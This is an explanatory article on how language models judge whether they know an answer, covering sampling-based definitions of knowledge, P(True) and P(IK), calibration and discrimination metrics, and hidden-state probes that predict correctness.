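# How language models judge whether they know the answer to a question

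## What it means to know an answer, and how self-assessment is scored

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but their wrong answers are usually written as fluently and confidently as their right ones. Researchers call a model's fluent, confident statement a hallucination if it is false or has no basis in what the model learned.

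Since 2022, many studies have examined whether a language model can tell when it knows the answer to a question. Researchers can ask a model how likely it is that the answer it just gave is right, or train it to predict from the question alone whether it will answer correctly. Any such judgement is a self-assessment. A good one would be useful because software built around the model could then look up a fact, or pass the question to a person, only when necessary. But whether a self-assessment is good depends on what counts as knowing an answer and how the judgement is scored, and neither is obvious.

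### From next-word probabilities to answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the probability of token xᵢ, given all the tokens before it, as Pr(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a raw score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

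The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a beginner's guide, explains that most models instead use temperature sampling. The program divides the raw scores by a number called the temperature, then draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. At temperature 1, the probability of "cat" stays at 0.659. It rises to about 0.86 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.50 at temperature 2. Because the draw is random, the same model can give two different answers to the same question.

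Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Everything after that is post-training, which consists of practice on examples of instructions and good replies, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high rating. Most of the facts a model knows seem to come from pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that a model learned new facts only slowly when they trained it further on question-and-answer pairs.

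A language model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each layer and token position. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from these numbers, such as whether the model's coming answer will be correct. A successful probe shows that a classifier trained on labelled examples can extract this information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

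### Knowing as a rate of success

Most researchers in this field define knowing by how often a model answers correctly when asked the same question many times. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the founding study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and used the share of correct answers as the score. A model that got 20 of the 30 right would score 0.67. When they needed a yes or no, they usually set the threshold at one half.

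Gekhman and colleagues later turned the share into labels. They put each question to a Google model under ten different prompts and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt. If the greedy answer was right under all ten prompts, as with "Who founded Science of Mind?" (Ernest Holmes), they called the fact highly known. If it was right under only some, they called the fact maybe known. For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model answered Belmopan under some prompts and, correctly, Punta Gorda under others. If only sampled answers were ever right, they called the fact weakly known, and if no answer was right, they called it unknown. In their dataset, 36% of the questions were unknown and 24% were highly known.

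Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, used a simpler scheme on questions about Arab culture. They drew eight samples at temperature 0.7 and labelled a fact known if at least 75% were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. They then drew fresh samples for about 5,000 facts to see whether the labels held. The label held for 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known facts, but only 59.6% of the weak ones. With eight samples, the known and unknown labels are therefore reliable, but the weak label is noisy. The labels also depend on the cut-offs. Aijaz and colleagues label a fact unknown if only one of the eight answers is right, whereas Gekhman and colleagues counted a fact as weakly known if even a single sample was correct.

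Lucky guesses can satisfy this definition. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". Since 74 of those integers are composite, a model that picks integers from that range at random will be right about three times in four without any idea of what "composite" means. The eight-sample scheme would still give it the label "known" about 65% of the time. Philosophers have long wanted to exclude lucky guesses from knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions for use on language models. A guess fails Crispin Sartwell's definition because it is not a belief, and Robert Nozick's because nothing justifies it.

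Requiring right answers across several wordings of a question, a common fix, would not help here, because random numbers do equally well under any wording. One would have to ask about particular numbers one by one. In practice this rarely matters, because most experiments use questions with one short answer that a random guess would almost never hit. It still matters for self-assessment, because a model that gave itself a 75% chance on this question would be making an excellent forecast of its own success, yet the forecast would be no evidence that it knew anything.

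The reverse problem arises when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that all 15 further samples match in meaning. The sampling definition correctly counts this as not knowing, since the share of right answers is zero. But applying that definition requires an answer key, which the model does not have. From inside the model, or judged only by how far the answers agree, a self-consistent error looks just like solid knowledge. Output consistency, meaning how concentrated a model's answers are on one option, is therefore different from knowing. This difference may matter more as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly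 more common.

A model may contain a fact even if none of its sampled answers are right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test of knowledge, which requires more than half of eight samples to be right on each of four questions. Two of the questions run in one direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in the other (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the original Wikipedia passage leading up to them, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models just the first token of the right answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers longer than one token. Some of that gain comes from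 information in the hint, but much of what the sampling definition counts as unknown is still in the model in some form. Some researchers therefore prefer to define knowledge by whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. The sampling definition is still the natural choice for scoring self-assessment, because the user gets the answer the model produces.

### Before the answer and after it

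A model makes a prospective judgement from the question alone and a retrospective judgement after it has produced an answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) collected both kinds from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models first saw only the question, were told not to solve it, and estimated, as a percentage, how likely they were to solve it correctly. After working the problem, they saw the question together with their own answer and gave the probability that the answer was correct.

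Judgements made before and after answering have different targets. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20 of 30 samples. Before it answers, the best forecast is 0.67, because which answer it will give is still a matter of chance. After it answers, a perfect judge would give 1 to each of the 20 correct answers and 0 to each of the 10 wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the names that the field still uses for these two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct, and P(IK), for "probability that I know", is the predicted chance that it will answer a given question correctly.

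Both differ from judging whether a question has an answer at all. No model without an internet connection can show the most-watched films on Netflix at this moment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, point out that tests built from such questions use the same list for every model, whereas known and unknown facts have to be identified separately for each model. Hidden states do carry signs that a question is unanswerable. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that probes for these signs transfer well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, such as a missing quantity in a maths problem. A model could be very good at detecting a missing quantity but unable to predict which obscure dates it will get right.

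### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A perfect score is zero. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while the standard version in the survey by Li and colleagues uses bins of equal width.

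Discrimination is how well the judgement ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

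The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one: (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)². A lower score is better, and always stating 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

A ten-question example can show how these measures differ. A model answers six questions correctly and four wrongly, and two forecasters estimate the probability that each answer is correct. Forecaster A gives every answer 0.6, while Forecaster B gives each right answer 0.9 and each wrong one 0.7.

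| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (share correct: 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.202 |

A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers rated 0.6 are right. But all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. B is badly overconfident. The answers it rated 0.9 were all right, a gap of 0.1, and those it rated 0.7 were all wrong, a gap of 0.7. Its ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. Yet B ranks all 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1, and its Brier score, (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.202, is better than A's 0.24.

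Replacing B's 0.9 with 1 and its 0.7 with 0 would make its ratings perfect. No similar correction works for A, because its ratings are the same for right and wrong answers. A is perfectly calibrated only because its rating matches the model's overall success rate, so good calibration alone cannot prove that a model knows which of its answers are right. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measures this knowledge as the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. Among the models tested there, the one with the lowest accuracy had the most informative confidence, so informative confidence is not simply a result of knowing more facts.

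*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found real datasets on which a model, like Forecaster A, had much the same distribution of confidence for its right and wrong answers. A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on some types of question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a model with an ECE of 0.045 across a Portuguese test set and 0.312 on the questions about dates and times, though ECE estimates tend to be too high for small groups.

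*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and discriminates weakly between its right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 it must still withhold about 28%, and the share drops below 5% only from 0.95 upwards. Published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

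An AUROC depends on which wrong answers are in the test. Tan and colleagues tested a method that samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.88 when the errors varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when the errors were consistent across samples.

Kale's results for GPT-5.4 on logic puzzles show why it helps to use both kinds of measure. Seeing its own solution brought the model's percentages closer to its actual success rate, and the ECE fell from 0.483 before solving to 0.286 after. But the model remained about as poor at telling the puzzles it had solved from the ones it had not. Its AUROC went from 0.679 to 0.690, a change well inside the margin of error.

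## Judging an answer after giving it

The most direct way to have a language model judge an answer it has given is to show it that answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues developed the standard form of this test in 2022. Many newer methods build on their measure, P(True), or use it as a baseline.

### How P(True) works

Suppose a model is asked who the first president of the United States was, and its answer, sampled once at temperature 1, is that George Washington was the first president. The researchers then give the model a second prompt that repeats the question, presents the model's sentence as a "proposed answer", offers the options (A) True and (B) False, and ends where the letter should follow. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A) as the next token.

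The probability of the answer's own words is another measure of confidence, but it can be low even when the model is sure of the fact, because the model may divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions. A true-or-false question avoids this by putting the whole judgement into one short label.

Later versions calculate P(True) slightly differently. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several forms of "True" and "False", such as those with a capital letter or a space in front, because a model may treat each form as a separate token. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, ask for Yes or No and divide the probability of Yes by the combined probability of Yes and No. If Yes gets 0.6 and No gets 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

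### The 2022 results

Kadavath and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models answered trivia questions (the TriviaQA dataset), supplied the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA), did arithmetic, solved school maths word problems (GSM8K) and wrote Python functions. On GSM8K and the coding problems, they had to judge a full written solution.

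The researchers began with a fixed prompt containing six worked examples of their own, which they called "zero-shot" because none of the examples came from the task being tested. The 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones, but the values were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost all were above 50%, whether the answer was right or wrong.

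Twenty examples from the task itself made calibration much better but did little to improve the AUROC. Like Forecaster B in the earlier example, the model could already rank its answers and mainly needed to adjust the probabilities it gave them. The examples probably help by showing how often answers to this kind of question are right. But somebody must already have marked answers from the same task.

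With the examples, answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Some of the small models' good scores are less meaningful, because these models got almost every coding problem wrong and could get a low Brier score with a P(True) near zero for every answer.

### Showing the model several of its own answers

The judgement improved again when the prompt included more of the model's own answers. For the question "Who was the third president?", the prompt lists five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then has to judge whether one of them, James Monroe, is correct. Combined with twenty examples, this format gave the best Brier score on every task. The extra samples helped significantly on all the tasks with short answers.

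A single sample shows little about how the model spreads probability across possible answers. "James Monroe" looks the same whether the model would give that answer nine times in ten or one time in ten. Five samples give a rough picture of the spread, and they may include both the right answer and a wrong one for the model to compare.

The extra samples helped less on GSM8K and code. Another experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, which drew 200 answers per question and measured how varied they were, suggests why. On trivia, a model was more likely to be right when its answers varied little. On coding problems, this pattern became less reliable as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked. A list of five such programs has no repeated answer to count, so the model would have to check each one to compare them.

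Asking a model to judge one answer while it can see others is different from asking it to pick the best. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compares several forms of self-evaluation on five models. Selecting among sampled answers produced some of the most accurate answers. But in five of six comparisons, the model's confidence in its selection was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones than confidence from any other form, including judging an answer on its own. This is probably because a comparison can show which answer is best without showing whether it is right.

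### A model's own answers and other people's

Before trying P(True) on the models' own answers, Kadavath and colleagues tried it on answers from existing multiple-choice tests. They took the correct option and a random wrong option for each question and asked the models whether each was true. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident at the extremes. Judging its own answers was harder, and the researchers suggest two reasons.

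Language models can have trouble judging their own answers for two reasons. First, a model's own wrong answer is one it found likely enough to write, so it tends to lie near the model's decision boundary, the line between answers it would accept and answers it would reject. A random wrong option, by contrast, may be absurd, such as Michael Jackson as the first president. Second, the models studied had no explicit way to tell their own text from text someone else supplied, since both arrive as tokens in the same prompt. A model therefore cannot take into account that it wrote the answer itself, and may mistake its own guess for outside information.

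A model's judgement of its earlier answer can be biased even when a chat system labels that answer as the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then choose again. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the others the researchers replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice, supposedly from another model. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although it had learned nothing new about the city.

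Simple copying does not explain this. In a follow-up task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model departed from the displayed answer in 74.5% of cases when that answer was a replacement, compared with 8.8% when it was the model's own. P(True) may be inflated in the same way, since the model always sees the answer it is judging.

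Contradiction has the opposite effect. When the supposed adviser disagreed, Gemma lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified, but it gave agreement roughly the right weight. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for P(True) in conversations. P(True) generally ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, but it changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer and barely changed when the user agreed or repeated the question.

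How well a model judges an answer may still depend less on whether it wrote the answer itself than on how capable the model that wrote it is. Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge samples from models of every other size. Samples from smaller models were easier for all the models to judge, including the small ones. If judging its own answers were the main difficulty, a small model should have had more trouble with them than with a large model's answers.

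Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same pattern in 15 newer models, each of which judged answers from all 15 and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the strong models' errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weak models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which gave a judge few signs of an error.

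### A question about the world

P(True) measures how likely a model considers an answer to be correct, not whether the model knows the answer. The same prompt works for answers from a person or another model. Accurate P(True) scores therefore show that a model can check a claim against what it has learned, but not that it has special information about itself. An outside judge that knows more may assess the model's answers more accurately.

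A judge that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also fail to check someone else's answer. Zhou and colleagues noticed that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, when judges rejected a correct solution, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

On factual questions, ignorance can instead make a model too ready to accept a claim, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about a man named Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% probability to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time. Since the candidates mostly exclude one another, their probabilities should add up to no more than about 100%. The total often exceeded that, and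 on average it was higher for questions the model had answered wrongly than for those it had answered correctly.

This suggests correcting the P(True) of the chosen answer by dividing it by the total for all candidates whenever that total exceeds 1. The two birth years would then get 50% each. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also give less weight to candidates that overlap in meaning. The model has to judge each candidate in a separate question. If it sees them all together, it can make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic, which removes the sign that it doesn't know the answer.

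### Agreement across samples

The main alternative to asking the model for a judgement is to sample several answers and use the share that match its main answer as the confidence in that answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared this agreement score with P(True) and with a combined score that averages agreement and their corrected P(True). The table gives the AUROC for each, with the ECE in brackets. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models.

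| Model and task | P(True) | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.817 (0.240) | 0.785 (0.236) | 0.879 (0.097) |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.644 (0.547) | 0.750 (0.220) | 0.786 (0.089) |
| Qwen3-8B, claims in biographies | 0.625 (0.433) | 0.771 (0.162) | 0.767 (0.076) |

Neither simple method is better in every case, and the combined score is much better calibrated than both. On TriviaQA, agreement across 100 samples still did worse than the combined score did with five samples and five alternative answers. The two signals carry different information. In a test with ten candidate answers per question, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to produce was also the one it rated most likely to be true for only 592 of 1,000 questions.

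To measure agreement between long answers, the researchers split each biography into single claims and checked whether other sampled biographies supported each one. For short answers, a signal that takes less compute can work just as well. On SimpleQA, the plain probability of GPT-4.1's answer had an AUROC of 0.800, slightly above that of the combined score, but an ECE of 0.263.

Agreement cannot detect the self-consistent errors described earlier, and on hard questions all these signals can be weak. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the model's stated numerical confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, those differences could easily be due to chance.

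P(True) can also do little better than chance. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested it on questions about tables and reported AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models. For a Gemini model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.507, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812. The model evidently had useful information about its answers that the true-or-false question did not elicit.

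### Reading the judgement from inside the model

Some of that information seems to form before anyone asks for it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B as it rated its own trivia answers. They focused on the line break right after the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so at that point it has not yet reached the request for a rating.

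The researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. In another experiment with a shorter prompt, they stopped the model from attending to the question and answer when it gave its rating, which had no more effect than a control. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, roughly twice as many as the control did. The model therefore seems largely to retrieve a judgement it has already made.

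That judgement reflects more than how probable the answer's words were. Measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Even so, stated confidence was no better than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens at picking out right answers (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

A separate trained network can estimate whether an answer is correct without using the model's stated rating. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built one called Gnosis, with about 5 million parameters. It takes the final layer's hidden states across the whole question and answer, along with the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained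 it on a model's automatically marked answers to about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions, leaving the model unchanged.

Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 for competition maths and 0.87 for trivia when judging answers by Qwen3 1.7B. A simpler probe that saw only the hidden state at the final answer token scored 0.86 and 0.71. This means that much of the useful information is spread across the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge that Gnosis was not trained on, Gnosis scored 0.80 and the probe 0.69.

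Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside judge that saw only the text, sometimes did better than Gnosis. It scored 0.90 on the same model's trivia answers, and on maths answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B it scored 0.92 to Gnosis's 0.85. Ghasemabadi and Niu did not compare Gnosis with P(True) or with agreement across samples. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested both methods on trivia with a Qwen3 model of the same size, and P(True) scored 0.72 and agreement 0.78. Gnosis looks strong against those figures, but the test conditions differed, and Gnosis had trained on tens of thousands of marked trivia answers, while the other two methods need no training.

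Gnosis came close to its best accuracy after seeing only 40% of an answer, even though it was trained only on complete ones. Software could therefore use it to stop a failing solution early. Gnosis also worked on larger models from the same family as the one it was trained on. A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B judged the maths answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself. Some signs of error are therefore common to related models, though Ghasemabadi and Niu found that the transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style.

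## Predicting success before answering

Gnosis can predict a failure once a model has written part of its answer. A prediction made from the question alone would let software look up the fact or switch to a stronger model without first generating a failed answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make this prediction, called P(IK), in 2022.

### Training a model to give P(IK)

The researchers considered having the model give its forecast in words. They asked it "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained it to reply with a percentage in steps of ten. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would help this version handle new kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gain. They therefore added an output head, a small component that turns the model's hidden state into a single probability. The head is separate from the part of the model that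 predicts the next token.

The training data came from the 30 marked answers per trivia question described earlier. The prompt included ten other questions with answers, which kept the replies in a format that a simple text comparison could mark. Each sampled answer became one training example, which paired the question alone with the label "I know" if the answer was right or "I don't know" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones therefore appeared 30 times, 20 times with "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

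During training, the model reads the question and the head outputs a probability p at the last token. The training penalty, called cross-entropy, is −ln p when the label is "I know" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "I don't know". For the question with 20 right samples, the average penalty over the 30 copies is

−(20 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p)) / 30

For a question the model answers correctly two-thirds of the time, the average penalty is 0.693 for a forecast of p = 0.5 and 0.838 for p = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.637, when the forecast matches the model's actual success rate of 2/3, even though each label only marks a single answer as right or wrong. Training adjusted the whole model along with the head, and required unusually large batches of 7,680 examples because single labels were so noisy.

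They then tested the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia questions it had not seen in training, counting a question as known if more than half of the model's 30 sampled answers were right. P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. The probabilities were very well calibrated on trivia, though smaller models did worse. Calibration was often poor on other kinds of task.

Because training changed the entire model, this result does not show whether the original model already had the information needed for the forecast or learned to make the forecast from thousands of marked questions. The researchers also noted that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model knows.

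### Supplying sources and hints

Kadavath and colleagues tested how P(IK) changes when information is added to the same question. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the model had trained only on questions without articles. Across the trivia dataset, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

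A second experiment added hints to school maths problems, a type of task that P(IK) training had not included. The good hints were worked solutions, cut off at various points, and P(IK) generally rose as more of the solution appeared. The wrong hints were the model's own solutions that had ended in a wrong answer. They produced lower P(IK) than good hints but still partly misled the model. Irrelevant hints, taken from the solutions to other problems, lowered P(IK).

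P(IK) is therefore a forecast of whether the model will answer correctly with whatever information is available. It can change even when the question's wording stays the same, and it reflects more than what the model learned in training, since a model can copy "Idaho" from the article without ever having known the fact.

The tests do not show how closely the forecast follows that information. A higher average does not show that the new probabilities are calibrated. A predictor that reacted only to text on the right topic would also give the rodeo question a higher score, because the article repeats much of the question's wording. The lower scores for wrong hints are only partial evidence against this explanation, since those hints still misled the model.

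In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter version of the article test, using confidence that models stated before answering. Each trivia question came with its correct article, an unrelated article, or a copy of the correct article in which another language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Averaged over four models, stated confidence was higher with the correct article than with the unrelated one in 78.6% of cases, but higher than with the altered one in only 21.4%. Ties count as failures, and models often give round numbers, which makes ties likely, so the second figure doesn't mean that confidence was usually higher with the altered article.

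Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the questions correctly with no article, 89% with the correct one and 36% with the altered one. It must often have known the answer that the altered article contradicted, yet its stated confidence rarely reflected the conflict. These models had no training in predicting whether they would answer correctly, so a trained P(IK) head might do better. Some sign of the conflict does appear once a model starts answering. Liu and colleagues computed a measure from the models' internal activity during the answer, and it favoured the correct article over the altered one in 79.2% of cases.

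### Probes that read only the question

Without retraining the model, a probe can show whether the model's hidden states contain information about whether it will answer correctly. If a probe that sees only the hidden states from the question predicts success on new questions, that information was present before the model produced its first answer token.

The name of a subject can be enough to predict roughly how well a model will answer questions about it. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. Their probe multiplies each number in this average by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts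 the sum into a value between 0 and 1. They trained it to predict the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. For example, one model's share of correct answers was 0.67 on 12 questions about George Washington.

On new subjects, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the actual shares, depending on the model. The correlation for the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page was at most 0.32. The probe's scores also changed with the model's knowledge. After the model was trained further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the scores for those subjects rose, while those for other subjects tended to fall. However, a probe whose only input is a subject's name gives the same prediction for every question about that subject, such as where Washington was born and what his father's name was.

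*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead used the hidden state at the last token of the full request. A small neural network, the probe, used this state to predict whether Llama 2 7B would hallucinate on 15 kinds of task, including question answering, summarization and translation. Its accuracy averaged 84%, and was 74% on dialogue and 96% on converting numbers. Each prediction took 0.05 seconds, while generating a reply of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds. The paper labelled only replies on which three automatic quality measures agreed, so the probe would probably be less accurate on borderline replies. The probe also missed some plain factual errors. For example, it predicted success on a question about a tough, flexible connective tissue containing collagen, but the model answered "ligaments" instead of "cartilage".

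A much simpler probe also works. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged the hidden states of questions the model later got right, μ₊, and of questions it got wrong, μ₋. The difference, w = μ₊ − μ₋, is a direction that points from failure towards success. A new question with hidden state h gets the score

(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose a hidden state had just two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of success. Its second number has no effect, because the two averages do not differ there. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but 160 marked questions were enough for robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set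 of more than 48,000.

The next table gives the AUROC on unseen trivia questions for this probe and two alternatives. The text-only predictor is trained on the same kind of right-or-wrong labels, but its input is a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model rather than the tested model's hidden states. Stated confidence is each model's own percentage estimate of how likely it was to answer correctly. Layers are numbered from 0.

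| Model | Best layer | Probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.619 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.570 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.515 |

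The signal is weak in the early layers and levels off around the middle of the model. Which layer is best matters little, because neighbouring layers often do almost equally well. Ji and colleagues also found that early layers did poorly, but their probe kept improving up to the deepest layers. This pattern makes sense if a model must first identify the subject of the question and gather what it has learned about it.

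The probe's scores behave much like confidence. Questions to which models replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer, scored at the low end of the scale, below most questions that the models tried and got wrong. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But the model also gave the correct birth year for the actor Jim Carter despite a very low score, and was ten years off for the writer A. A. Milne despite a very high one.

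### How much the wording of the question reveals

The text-only predictor beat the probe on five of the six models in the table, and a version using decision trees beat it on all six. This suggests that much of what the probe predicts on ordinary trivia can also be learned from the question's wording. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained both methods on trivia and applied them to other factual questions, the probe usually did better, though neither worked well on school maths problems. On whether the signal is specific to one model, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen and Llama models trained to forecast from the question alone predicted each other's success about as well as their own.

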